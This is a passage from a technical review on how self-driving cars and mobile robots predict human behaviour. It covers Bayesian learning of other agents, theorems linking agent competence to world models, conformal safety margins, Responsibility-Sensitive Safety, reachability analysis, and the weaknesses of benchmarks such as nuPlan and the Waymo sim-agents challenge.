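Meulemans and colleagues also object that standard theory treats the agent as separate from its environment. A driver on a motorway is part of what other drivers forecast. To predict the driver behind, a merging car has to account for what that driver expects it to do, which depends on what the driver thinks the car will predict, and so on without end. Swamy and colleagues stop this regress by letting the modelled person know the car's plan. Some earlier learning algorithms stop it by assuming that the other agents do not anticipate anyone's learning, which is false if every agent makes that assumption.

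Each agent can learn the others' behaviour from evidence. A Bayesian agent starts with a list of hypotheses, gives each a weight, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule after every observation.

Suppose a driver yields nine times in ten, but a car gives that hypothesis a weight of only 1 per cent and gives the other 99 per cent to the hypothesis that the driver yields half the time. After ten encounters in which the driver yields nine times, the weight of the true hypothesis rises to 29 per cent. After 20 encounters with 18 yields, it is 94 per cent. If the car had initially given the true hypothesis a weight of zero, the weight would have stayed at zero.

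The true hypothesis therefore needs some initial weight, however small. Game theorists call this condition a grain of truth. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed in 1993 that if all the players in a repeated game meet it, their predictions become accurate and their play approaches a Nash equilibrium.

The condition is hard to meet when the others are also learning. If the driver's real policy is missing from the car's list, the designer can add it. But the longer list changes the car's best policy, which may now be missing from the driver's list. Adding it there changes the driver's best policy, which may then be missing from the car's list. The lists have to contain the best policies of agents who use those same lists.

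#### Agents that predict themselves

Meulemans and colleagues propose an agent that treats itself as part of the world, using a single set of hypotheses to predict both its own next action and what it will observe. Its choices are therefore evidence about what similar agents will do. If two copies of a program play one round of the prisoner's dilemma, each can expect the other to choose as it does, so cooperating is the better choice. Two robotaxis with the same software might coordinate this way, but a human driver resembles the software far less.

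The universal version of this agent is an ideal that no computer could run, because its hypotheses include every universe that a computer program could generate, with more weight on the simpler ones. All the agents must also consult the same oracle, an imaginary device that gives mutually consistent answers about everyone's behaviour, and people have no such device. Meulemans and colleagues expect practical approximations, including neural networks, to violate the grain-of-truth condition, and they leave open how much of the benefit would remain.

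Prediction does not make up for missing experience either. An agent that predicts disaster whenever it departs from its usual behaviour will never do so, and never gathers the evidence to correct the prediction. The black-box planner that always waited for the other driver had a similar problem.

### What a competent agent must have learned

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, use what an agent can do to work out what it must have learned. Their agent receives a goal along with the current situation. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest sequence. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if, for every goal of depth n or less, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

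Let P be the probability that a certain action in a certain situation leads to a certain next situation. Richens and colleagues prove that the agent's policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every such probability, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The estimate improves as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals. But an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes can be optimal without encoding any of these probabilities.

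The proof works by offering the agent bets. In a driving version, the car will edge over in front of a driver 50 times, and the driver slows down 30 per cent of the time. Before it starts, the agent must take one action to bet that the driver will slow down at most k times, or another to bet on more than k. The tester repeats the bet for k = 0, 1, 2 and so on. An agent that bets optimally switches from "more" to "at most" at k = 15, and 15/50 gives the probability of 0.3. The tester needs to see only these first actions and does not have to know how the agent was trained.

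Richens and colleagues tried a simplified version of the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states, five actions and no other agents. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's conditions, but the recovered model's average error was still low, and it fell as the agents mastered deeper goals.

### Why rare reactions can go unlearned

For an agent that never does worse than the best possible (δ = 0) on goals of depth 51, the bound is

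- at P = 0.5, √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1
- at P = 0.001, √(0.001998 / 50) ≈ 0.006

The second error is six times the probability itself, although it looks smaller than the first. So an agent would be well within the bound even if its policy implied that the event never happens.

In a bet on 50 tries, an event that happens once in a thousand times has a 95 per cent chance of not happening at all, so the best bet is that it won't. That is also the best bet if the true rate is one in a hundred, or zero. An optimal agent would choose differently from an agent that thought the event impossible only when the bet covered at least 693 tries. The error bound shrinks to the size of the probability only when n reaches about 2,000.

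A car must allow for a pedestrian who steps out in front of it at close range, even if this happens only once in a thousand encounters. An agent may learn about such people, but the theorem does not guarantee that it will.

### When people count as part of the environment

The theorem assumes that the agent observes the situation fully and follows a deterministic policy. It also assumes that the number of situations is finite, that every situation can be reached from every other, and that the probabilities never change.

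People fit this description only if their reactions stay fixed. If a driver slows 30 per cent of the time when a car edges over at a given distance and speed, that is a fact about the environment, like the grip of the tyres. The people in La Rochelle and Trikala who learned that the automated minibus always stopped do not fit, because a few weeks later they behaved differently at the same positions and speeds. A designer could make the probability fixed again by treating what people have learned as part of the situation, but the vehicle cannot observe that directly, so the assumption of full observation would fail instead.

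The proof's other assumptions also fit driving poorly. The bets require the agent to be able to return to an earlier situation and try again, which is impossible after a fatal crash. A driving policy also does not learn to bet on how often a driver will brake. GIGAFLOW's policy accepts different destinations and driving styles, but this range of goals is much narrower than the one the proof uses.

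The theorem therefore neither establishes nor rules out that cars trained by self-play contain a model of other drivers. The Overcooked agent that anticipated its partner's moves shows that a policy can learn such information, although that agent was also trained to predict the next state.

### Random choices and hidden states

In 2026 several researchers relaxed these assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to policies that choose at random, though with a looser error bound than the original. The failure rate must be below one half, because an agent that tossed a coin for every bet would do at least half as well as the best agent, yet its choices would reveal nothing about a world model.

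Lu, Wu and colleagues (*World Models in Pieces*, 2026) question whether any realistic agent could be competent at every goal. They prove that, for any margin, an agent that decides from the present situation alone and is not optimal will fall short by that margin on some sufficiently deep goal. They instead certify one transition at a time, using only bets about that transition. With no failures, their error bound is 1/(2(n + 1)), however rare the event.

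| Error bound at goal depth 51, with no failures | P = 0.5 | P = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Original theorem | 0.10 | 0.006 |
| Policies that may choose at random | 0.18 | 0.066 |
| One certified transition | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Each of the three bounds is at least as large as the probability of the rare event. In one of Cifuentes's proofs, which uses simpler goals, the procedure sets the estimate for a sufficiently rare transition to zero. Lu and colleagues' certificate is also difficult to apply to people, because the tester must check the agent against the true probability, which can be read from a simulated driver's code but is unknown for a real driver.

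Cifuentes also extends the result to agents that cannot see the whole situation. But the goals in this extension still refer to the hidden situation, so an agent can achieve one without knowing that it has. If goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may be optimal without knowing the hidden facts. A car's instructions mostly concern things it can observe, such as arriving without hitting anyone, so the extension gives little assurance that the car will learn whether a pedestrian has noticed it.

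#### What the agent has to remember

In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that faces one of several hidden conditions, fixed throughout an episode. If two conditions call for different actions in the same visible situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memory contents in each. They illustrate this in a grid world, but another driver's attentiveness would also fit their definition of a hidden condition if it stayed the same for a whole merge.

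The theorem applies only if the agent's shortfall from the best possible reward is below

½ × (chance of reaching the situation) × (discount for delay) × (cost of the wrong action)

With a penalty of 10 for a wrong action, a discount of 0.9 and a situation that arises in half of all episodes, the limit is 2.25. If the situation arises once in a thousand episodes, the limit is 0.0045. An agent could ignore the difference between the two drivers in that rare situation and still look almost perfect.

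*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that do well on average over a set of bets, including agents that choose at random and see only part of the situation. To do well, the agent needs to make only the distinctions that the bets test. When the agent bets on whether something will happen, the right answer is the same for every probability below one half. To recover the probability, the tester has to ask whether the event is more likely than winning a lottery with known odds, and repeat the question for many lotteries with different odds.

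A heavy penalty for crashes can act like one of those lotteries. If the penalty is 1,000 for hitting a pedestrian and 1 for waiting, driving on is worthwhile only when the chance of a collision is below one in a thousand, so the best policy depends on whether a pedestrian poses more or less risk than that. Designers can use this to make rare reactions count in training, but only if the human proxies produce those reactions often enough for the policy to learn from them.

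Even a perfect record of how people respond to each action may not show what a particular person would have done if the car had acted differently. Suppose 10 per cent of pedestrians cross when a car holds its speed and 40 per cent cross when it brakes. Among those who crossed in front of a braking car, the share who would have crossed anyway could be anywhere from zero to a quarter. Nayebi shows that such counterfactuals cannot in general be recovered from the agent's bets, so an investigator could not use the bets to settle whether braking caused a particular person to step out.

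### From an encoded model to a usable one

Richens and colleagues argue that their theorem removes a key motivation for model-free methods, since a general agent cannot avoid learning a model. They acknowledge that the theorem proves only that the agent's policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses that model to plan. Researchers can test whether the agent uses the model by altering the internal activity that seems to represent some feature, such as a driver's attention, and checking whether the agent's action changes to match.

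Any model of others that a model-free agent learns is also hard to inspect. The betting procedure needs a policy that accepts bets as goals, and a car trained only to reach its destination doesn't have one. With a separate predictor, engineers can compare each forecast with what the person did a second later, so they can see its mistakes even when no crash results.

Correcting a mistake depends on knowing where it is. *ToM4AI 2026*, a workshop volume edited by Alon, Barnby and colleagues, includes a simple example from outside robotics, in which a program introduces students to one another. If the program wrongly records that a student lives in Seoul and the student objects, it traces the error to the step that read the student's introduction and changes the entry to Atlanta. Similarly, an engineer could raise the probability that a theory-of-mind model assigns to pedestrians in one city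 stepping into the road, and the planner would immediately leave them more room. A black-box predictor has no such value to edit and needs new data. A model-free policy needs new human proxies and further training, which may change its behaviour elsewhere, as happened when Trautman and Patel retrained SARL.

An explicit model can be just as wrong about people as an implicit one, but engineers can find its errors, and a planner can use the corrected model in situations that never came up in training.

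## Keeping people safe when the model of them is wrong

Engineers can correct a model of people between journeys, but a robot also has to cope with wrong forecasts while it is moving. A shopper may turn back for a forgotten item, or a driver may brake for something the car's sensors can't detect. Designers therefore add safeguards that limit the harm from these errors. Every safeguard slows the robot or makes it leave more room, and most still depend on some assumption about people.

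### Noticing that a forecast is failing

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, start from the rational-choice model, in which the number β sets how consistently a person picks the best option. They treat β as a measure of how well the model fits the person at the moment. The planner keeps a weight for each of about ten values of β and updates the weights after every step u that the person takes:

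new weight of β ∝ P(u | β) × old weight of β

Suppose a person is 3 m from a known goal and can step 1 m ahead, left or right. Going straight makes the whole walk 3 m long, while stepping sideways first makes it 4.16 m. To keep the sum short, the planner considers only two values, β = 3 for a good fit and β = 0.1 for a poor one, and starts with 80 per cent of the weight on the good fit. A step to the left has a probability of 0.0288 if β = 3 and 0.320 if β = 0.1. If the person steps left, the weight on the good fit becomes

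0.8 × 0.0288 / (0.8 × 0.0288 + 0.2 × 0.320) ≈ 0.26

When the person next faces the same three options, the forecast probability of a step straight ahead is 51 per cent, down from 83, and the probability of each sideways step is 24 per cent, up from 9. A single surprise has widened the forecast, and it narrows again if the person goes back to walking towards the goal. The planner also gives less weight to older evidence, since a model that fitted a minute ago may not fit now.

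Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated drone, which rejected any point on its path where it calculated more than a 1 per cent chance of a collision. They compared a drone that updated β with drones that kept β fixed at a high or a low value. Updating did no harm when the model of people was right, and it helped in two settings where the model was wrong. When people walked round a coffee spill that the drone did not know about, the updating drone almost always kept a safe distance and arrived sooner than the other two. When people headed for a destination missing from the drone's list, all three drones kept similar distances, but the updating one was several seconds faster.

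The total risk of a path can exceed the 1 per cent threshold because the planner treats the risk at the most dangerous single moment as the risk of the whole path. If ten moments each carried an independent risk of 1 per cent, the total would be 9.6 per cent. Fisac and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is optimistic and rely on frequent replanning to compensate. They also assume that the person does not react to the drone, so replayed walks suited the method.

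The other drawback is computing time. *A Scalable Framework For Real-Time Multi-Robot, Multi-Human Collision Avoidance* (2018) extends the approach to several robots and people, and describes how the possible interactions multiply with each person added. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier demonstrations handled at most two people and needed a slow robot. Its method simulates many possible walks in parallel on a graphics processor, and estimates β and the person's goal together. It updates its forecasts 125 times a second, about 300 times faster than an equivalent program on an ordinary processor.

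### Margins based on past errors

Conformal prediction measures how wrong earlier forecasts were and adds a margin of that size to the next one. The designer collects n forecast errors from separate encounters, sorts them and chooses an acceptable miss rate α. As *Safe-Ballbot* (2026) sets out, the margin is

q = the k-th smallest error, where k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

With 99 recorded errors and an allowed miss rate of 10 per cent, k is 90, so the planner uses the 90th smallest error as its safety margin. If that error is 0.6 m, the planner keeps an extra 0.6 m from each predicted position, and a new person will be within 0.6 m of the forecast at least 90 per cent of the time.

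This holds for any predictor, however crude, and any pattern of human movement, as long as the new encounter and the recorded ones are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest.

The guarantee covers one moment of the forecast. To cover ten moments together at 90 per cent, the designer can allow a 1 per cent miss rate at each, but with 99 records the margin at each moment then becomes the largest error recorded there. The guarantee is also an average over encounters. If a tenth of the pedestrians are children, a margin that held for every adult and failed for every child would still meet the 90 per cent target. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) points out that no method can guarantee coverage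 in each specific situation from a finite set of records, unless the margin includes every possible outcome. It instead provides a separate guarantee within each of several groups of situations.

#### When people react to the margin

*Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction* (2022) assumes that people's paths come from an unknown but fixed distribution. A robot that influences people changes this distribution. Suppose a designer records pedestrians around a car that passes close to them, calculates a safety margin from the prediction errors and gives it to the planner. The car now keeps further away, so pedestrians behave differently and the recorded errors no longer apply. Measuring the errors again changes the margin, which changes the car's path and therefore how pedestrians behave.

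Binny and Dixit (2025), in *Who Moved My Distribution?*, repeat the measurement until the margin stops changing. In each round they move the margin only part of the way to the newly measured value, so that the other vehicles' behaviour does not shift too abruptly. They tested this on simulated vehicles that crossed a circle and reacted to one another. Only one vehicle used a margin in the two-vehicle test, while all of them did in the three-vehicle test. They defined success as reaching the goal within 30 seconds without a collision, and included only successful runs in the travel times.

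| Margin | Two vehicles: collisions | Success | Time | Three vehicles: collisions | Success | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 57.0% | 6.1 s | 35.2% | 24.5% | 8.7 s |
| Measured once | 0.0% | 90.5% | 7.6 s | 2.3% | 88.5% | 11.0 s |
| Measured repeatedly | 0.5% | 96.5% | 6.7 s | 1.0% | 87.5% | 13.3 s |
| Measured repeatedly, predictor retrained | 1.5% | 97.0% | 6.8 s | 0.0% | 97.0% | 11.9 s |

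The margin measured once was too wide in the test with two vehicles and too narrow in the test with three. With two vehicles, only 0.3 per cent of positions fell outside it, although 15 per cent were allowed, and some runs ended in deadlock. With three vehicles, 40 per cent of positions fell outside it, when the target was 10 per cent. A designer therefore can't correct for reactions simply by adding a little extra room.

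The guarantee for repeated measurement holds only once the process has settled, and it may not settle. In the three-vehicle test, the margins started to change again when Binny and Dixit ran more rounds without retraining the predictor.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, provide a guarantee for every round. Before the robot changes its plan, they add the most that people's paths could shift in response:

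new margin = q + κ × |new margin − old margin|

Here q is the margin measured under the old plan, and κ is an upper limit on how far a person's path can shift for each metre of change in the margin. Suppose the old margin is 2 m, the measured one is 0.8 m and κ is 0.2. The new margin is then 1 m, because the margin shrinks by 1 m and 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 1. The robot approaches the smaller margin in steps, and each step allows for how the person may react to it.

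In a simulation with one car and one pedestrian, the margin shrank from a large starting value to about 0.78 m and still contained at least 90 per cent of the pedestrian's paths, as intended. A margin of about 0.54 m, measured only once, contained almost none of them. Repeated measurement without the allowance also failed in the early rounds. Not all of these failures were near-collisions, because the simulated pedestrian moved away from the car and could leave the margin on the safe side.

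The method's weak point is κ, which is itself a model of how people react to the car. A pedestrian at the kerb may switch from waiting to crossing because the car brakes slightly harder, which suddenly shifts their path by several metres. A κ large enough to allow for this would rule out most of the progress, and the proof that the margin settles holds only for κ below one third. The method also requires a first margin that is already safe. The researchers ran 1,000 encounters per round, which would take longer on a street than in a simulator.

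#### Adjusting the margin on the move

A robot can also update its margin during a journey, widening it after a forecast misses and narrowing it while forecasts hold. *CoCoNav* does this separately for each moment of its forecast. Over a long run, the share of time steps in which the robot is too close to someone is at most

permitted miss rate + a term that shrinks with time + share of steps with an exception

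An exception is a step in which the robot fails to track a nearby person or finds no action that passes its safety check. The bound holds even if people change, but it limits only the average over time, so all the misses could come in the few minutes when the robot passes a school gate.

Wide margins can also bring back the freezing robot problem. *CoCoNav* therefore plans with the margin as a preference, then strictly checks whether the plan keeps to it. If the plan fails, the robot tries holding still, slowing or turning while it brakes, and if none of those passes, it brakes anyway. In a simulated crowd of eight, treating the margin as a nearly absolute limit gave an average journey of 46.8 seconds and a closest approach of 0.65 m. Treating it as a preference without the check gave 26.8 seconds and 0.52 m, and adding the check gave 28.8 seconds and 0.56 m.

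In the same kind of crowd, an older way of updating margins made them so large that the robot reached its goal in only 20 per cent of runs. With *CoCoNav*'s margins, it reached its goal in every run but collided in 20 per cent of them, compared with 10 per cent for the older method. The difference in arrivals is much too large to be chance, but with so few runs, the difference in collisions could be.

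The margin also grows with the number of people. *CoCoNav* calculates a single margin from everyone's forecast errors, as the square root of the sum of their squares. If the forecasts for four people are each wrong by 0.3 m, the combined error is 0.6 m, and the robot needs that much room around each person.

*When Environments Shift* (2026) addresses differences between the training data and the place where the robot works, such as denser traffic, poorer visibility or different social norms. It calculates margins meant to hold despite these differences.

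### Rules based on reasonable behaviour

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) sets limits on what other road users can reasonably do and requires the car to be safe within those limits, whereas the methods so far start from a forecast. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) developed it at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Their paper, *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, bases RSS on the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care not to harm others. Its rules include not hitting anyone from behind, not cutting in recklessly, and not taking right of way that others haven't given.

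For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

or zero if this is negative. The following car has speed v, takes ρ seconds to respond, may accelerate at up to a during that time, and then brakes at b or harder. The car ahead has speed w and brakes at no more than B. The formula adds up the distance the following car needs to stop in the worst case and subtracts the distance the car ahead covers while it stops.

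Suppose both cars travel at 15 m/s, with a response time of 0.5 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and braking of up to 8 m/s² by the car ahead. Then

d = 7.5 + 0.4 + 34.0 − 14.1 = 27.8 m

Only the assumption about the driver ahead varies in the table. The last column shows how many cars an hour could use a lane if each was 4.5 m long and kept exactly the required gap.

| Hardest braking expected of the car ahead | Safe gap | Cars per hour |
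|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 23.2 m | 1,950 |
| 8 m/s² | 27.8 m | 1,670 |
| No limit, as if it could stop dead | 41.9 m | 1,160 |

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which brakes as required whenever the gap becomes unsafe will never hit the car ahead, provided the car ahead stays within the assumed braking limit and does not reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has a computer-checked proof that the rule prevents collisions between cars in a lane. But if the designer assumes a limit of 6 m/s² and the driver ahead brakes at 8, the following car could, in the worst case, hit the stopped vehicle at about 6 m/s, even though the mathematics is correct. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues acknowledge that no proof can establish how hard people brake. They want regulators to set the values, since a higher limit makes the model true more often and the driving more defensive.

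RSS is meant to guarantee that the car won't cause a crash, but other cars can still hit it. For example, a car boxed in on a motorway can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. The rules also allow the car to influence how others drive. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues think it would be too cautious to let a car change lanes only if nobody else would have to adjust.

The calculation is cheap, because the car can work out a limit on its acceleration for each nearby vehicle separately and obey the strictest.

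#### Standards for roads and factories

IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the kinds of reasonably foreseeable behaviour by other road users that a safety model for automated driving has to take into account, such as how hard a vehicle ahead may brake. It does not set numerical values for these assumptions, so two manufacturers could both follow it and keep gaps of 23.2 m and 27.8 m in the same traffic.

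Factories have a similar rule for robots that work near people without a fence. The current edition of ISO 10218, the safety standard for industrial robots, dates from 2025 and takes in speed and separation monitoring from an earlier technical specification, ISO/TS 15066. The robot must slow down or stop before a person comes closer than

S = u(T + t) + vT + s + C + Z

Here u is the person's speed towards the robot and v is the robot's speed towards the person. T is the time the system takes to react, t is the time the robot then takes to stop, and s is the distance it covers while stopping. C allows for a hand or arm that gets past the sensor before it responds, and Z allows for errors in the measured positions. If the system does not measure the person's speed, the earlier specification assumes 1.6 m/s.

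For a robot arm that moves at 1 m/s, reacts in 0.1 s and stops in a further 0.3 s over 0.15 m, with 0.3 m for C and Z together, the separation distance is 0.64 + 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.3 = 1.19 m. The rule assumes that the person is heading straight for the robot, so it needs no forecast of where they are going. It still assumes a speed, however, and someone who runs at 4 m/s covers 1.6 m in the 0.4 s that the robot takes to react and stop, which is more than the whole separation distance.

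### Planning for every possible movement

Reachability analysis assumes only that people have physical limits, such as a top speed, and not that they will behave reasonably. It uses these limits to calculate the reachable set, which contains every position a person could get to within a given time. The robot then either stays out of that set or stops before the person arrives.

The cost becomes clear with a delivery robot that travels at 1 m/s, takes 0.2 s to respond and brakes at 1 m/s². It needs 1.2 s and 0.7 m to stop. To be stationary before a person ahead can reach it, it has to start braking at a distance of 0.7 m plus 1.2 times the person's speed:

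| Behaviour guarded against | Distance at which the robot must brake |
|---|---|
| The person stands still | 0.7 m |
| The person walks towards it at 1.4 m/s | 2.4 m |
| The person runs towards it at 5 m/s | 6.7 m |

A robot that used the last row would hardly move on a busy pavement, although very few people there would ever run at it.

A compromise is to guard against only the likely movements while the forecasts hold, and to widen that set towards every possible movement when they fail. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies this to a car with right of way approaching a junction at 21 m/s. Another driver pulls out early from a line of stopped cars. The neural predictor had forecast that this driver would stay put, partly because the cars alongside did. When the driver moved off, the planner lowered its confidence estimate for the predictor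 and widened the set. It detected the danger 47.8 m before the stop line, compared with 5.83 m without the confidence estimate, when the car crashed despite full braking.

Stopping at the line from 47.8 m takes a deceleration of 4.6 m/s², which ordinary brakes can manage on a dry road. From 5.83 m it takes about 38 m/s², which no road car can reach. This is one scene, chosen to illustrate the method, so we can infer little from it about how often the wider set would make the car brake unnecessarily. *Reachability-Based Confidence-Aware Probabilistic Collision Detection in Highway Driving* (2023) applies the same idea to motorways and tests it on both risky and non-risky cut-ins, the latter of which can reveal false alarms.

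### Safety layers over learned policies

A survey by Shen, Gupta and colleagues (2026), *Learning-Based Motion Planning for Dynamic Environments*, lists limited safety guarantees among the main weaknesses of policies that choose the robot's movements directly. Any of the safeguards above can be placed between such a policy and the motors to allow, alter or replace each action the policy proposes. RSS suits this use because its rules apply to the car's actions, regardless of how the car chooses them.

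Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues put a layer of this kind over a learned policy for a simulated drone flying among five others. At each step the layer picks

the action closest to the policy's choice, such that next clearance ≥ (1 − γ) × present clearance

for every other drone, where clearance is the distance left after subtracting the safety margin. If the clearance is 2 m and γ is 0.3, the next one must be at least 1.4 m. The drone can approach others, but more and more slowly as it uses up the room. As the margin shrank from 8 m to about 1 m over successive rounds, the drone's score for progress rose from about 1.6 to 2.7. No version of the layer had a collision, including those with no allowance for reactions. The researchers put this down to the other drones, which had learned to avoid everyone. The test therefore shows what a smaller margin gains in progress, but it can't show whether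 the allowance prevents crashes.

*End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (Van Der Meer, Garulli and colleagues, 2026) compares learned policies with and without a layer that limits the robot's speed and turning. The layer uses the latest laser scan to keep the robot's next position from overlapping anything the scan detected. The policies were compared in simulated crowds among walls and boxes. During training, the simulated people could not see the robot, so the policies had to learn to avoid people who would not make way. The people could see the robot during the tests.

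| Method | Hit a person | Hit an obstacle | Ran out of time | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned policy, no layer | 0.2% | 12.6% | 0.9% | 86.3% |
| Learned policy with layer | 0.2% | 1.5% | 5.4% | 92.9% |
| JESSI: layer and explicit detection of people | 0.0% | 1.8% | 4.0% | 94.2% |
| Risk-aware planner, no learned policy | 0.1% | 1.8% | 18.5% | 79.6% |
| Dynamic window planner, no learned policy | 0.0% | 0.0% | 32.1% | 67.9% |

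The layer removed most of the collisions with obstacles and caused some runs to time out, but the net gain was clear. The version with the layer also represented its actions differently from the version without it, so the layer may not account for all of the improvement. The planner that had no collisions failed to reach its destination in nearly a third of its runs. The risk-aware planner often froze when its uncertainty about people's positions grew too large.

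The layer made no difference to collisions with people, which were already rare. It checks only the next quarter of a second and is designed for things that stand still, such as walls. In a second test, with more open space, the policy stayed more than 0.5 m from everyone for 81 per cent of its path with the layer and 87 per cent without it. The figure was 90 per cent for JESSI, which estimates each person's position and velocity and how uncertain those estimates are.

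Designers often limit safety layers built on forecasts of people so that the robot keeps moving, which creates a different weakness. *Risk-Sensitive Crowd Navigation with Adaptive Ellipsoidal Conformal Prediction* (2026) gives a learned policy conformal margins with a target miss rate of 10 per cent, but caps their size. Once a margin reaches the cap, that rate is no longer guaranteed. Margins are most likely to reach the cap when people behave unlike those in the training data and the forecast errors suddenly grow.

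## Testing models of people

A safety margin based on past forecast errors is only as reliable as the test that measured them. Researchers test models of people, and the machines that rely on them, in four main ways, but a machine that coordinates badly can do well in any of these tests. They can measure forecast errors, replay recordings of people around the machine, simulate people who react to it, or put it among live people.

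### Forecast error

The usual measure of a forecast is its average displacement error:

error = the average over time of ‖predicted position − actual position‖

This distance does not show whether the error would change the robot's plan. Suppose a person and a robot walk towards each other in a corridor, and each has to move aside. The table gives the person's sideways position as seen from the robot. Both forecasts are right about the person's forward movement.

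| | After 1 s | After 2 s | After 3 s | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the person does | 0.1 m right | 0.3 m right | 0.5 m right | |
| Forecast A | 0.1 m left | 0.2 m left | 0.3 m left | 0.5 m |
| Forecast B | 0.5 m right | 1.0 m right | 1.5 m right | 0.7 m |

With forecast A, the robot moves to its right and blocks the person. With forecast B, it moves to its left and the two pass each other, although B's average error is 40 per cent larger.

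Some researchers score a program on only the closest of its several forecasts. A program that always offered both "left" and "right" would then score well, but its forecasts would not help the robot decide which way to go.

Similar problems arise when researchers score a car's own plan by its distance from what a human driver did. In nuPlan's open-loop test, the planner never controls the car, and its score depends on how closely its plan matches the recorded driver's path. In a closed-loop test, the planner drives the car, and the score reflects safety, progress and comfort. *When Planners Meet Reality* (Hagedorn, Donkov and colleagues, 2025) lists both scores, out of 100, for a range of planners. One of them, PDM-Open, receives only the lane's centre line and the car's own motion, so it cannot detect other vehicles. It scores 86 in the open-loop test but 50 when it drives among replayed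 traffic. The rule-based IDM planner scores 38 in the first test and 76 in the second.

### Log replay

In log replay, the road users around the test car repeat real movements recorded in an encounter with a different driver, so they cannot react to the test car. *NuPlan* (2021), which introduced the benchmark of the same name, attributes the vast majority of interventions in closed-loop simulation to traffic that cannot react. According to Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023) in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, replay also makes people seem far more aggressive than they are, because the replayed road users never leave their recorded path.

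Replay can also make a planner look better than it is. If a driver in the recording slowed to let the original car merge, the gap opens no matter what the test car does. The collision rates measured for self-play policies in replayed traffic could therefore be too high or too low.

In Hagedorn and colleagues' results, the recorded human driver scores 94 among the traffic from the same recording. When that driver's path stays fixed and simulated vehicles react around it, the score falls to 80 with IDM traffic and 76 with SMART, the network that imitates recorded drivers. The score falls because the recorded path no longer fits what the other vehicles do.

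Even in nuPlan's reactive mode, only the vehicles react. Pedestrians and cyclists follow their recorded paths because, according to *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), their behaviour is often uncooperative and hard to model. A planner can therefore score highly on this benchmark without ever negotiating with a pedestrian.

### Scoring simulated road users for realism

Simulated road users can react, but their reactions need testing too. Montali and colleagues consider vehicles controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) too accommodating, whereas vehicles replayed from recordings don't react at all. They designed the Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge, which scores simulated traffic by how well it matches recordings. Given one second of a recorded scene, each entry must produce 32 versions of the next eight seconds, with up to 128 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians.

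The original score uses nine measurements, including speed, distance to the nearest object, collisions and leaving the road. For each measurement, the program sorts the simulated values into bins and finds the share that falls in the same bin as the recorded value. It then calculates

m = exp(the average over time of log(share))

If the share is 0.5 for half the time and 0.125 for the other half, m is 0.25. The final score is a weighted average of the nine values of m. In 2023, an exact copy of the recording scored 0.722, the best entry scored 0.645, and vehicles that kept a constant velocity scored 0.287.

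Unlike displacement error, this approach allows for people behaving in more than one reasonable way. The winning entry had an average displacement error of 3.9 m, higher than the 2.1 m of a lower-ranked entry.

The main weakness for testing coordination is that entrants control the automated car as well as the simulated people, and their score depends on how closely both match the recording. A good score therefore does not show how the simulated people would respond if the car did something unusual, such as cutting in close. Montali and colleagues suggest testing entries with car planners that the entrants do not control. According to Waymo's *Sim Agents* page, each scene also has only one recorded future, so the data cannot show what the same people would have done if the car had acted differently.

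In *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, Cornelisse identifies further problems with a later version of the score, in which collisions and leaving the road make up half the total. Adding one collision to each of the 32 versions of a scene lowered the score of an otherwise perfect copy from 0.82 to 0.57, but adding a collision at every moment of a single version barely changed it.

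Errors in the data matter too. In a sample of 5,000 scenes, 4.2 per cent of the recorded paths contained a collision and 16.3 per cent left the road. Cornelisse attributes nearly all the collisions to labelling errors. Simulated drivers that copied the recordings exactly, but never collided or left the road, scored only 0.72, which would have placed them 35th out of 36 on the leaderboard.

A simulated driver can also score high on realism without driving competently. In Cornelisse and colleagues' tests, SMART had a higher realism score than self-play with human data (0.755 versus 0.725), but it collided more often and reached its destination less often.

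### How the traffic changes the ranking

Hagedorn and colleagues tested 13 planners, first with IDM traffic and then with SMART traffic. On the standard scenes, nearly every score fell with SMART, usually by two to eight points. The table shows the scores of six of the planners in 280 hard scenes and in lane changes through very dense traffic.

| Planner | Hard scenes, IDM | Hard scenes, SMART | Dense lane changes, IDM | Dense lane changes, SMART |
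|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaRL, reinforcement learning | 85 | 82 | 66 | 29 |
| PDM-Closed, rules | 76 | 74 | 62 | 46 |
| PLUTO, imitation and rules | 76 | 69 | 48 | 37 |
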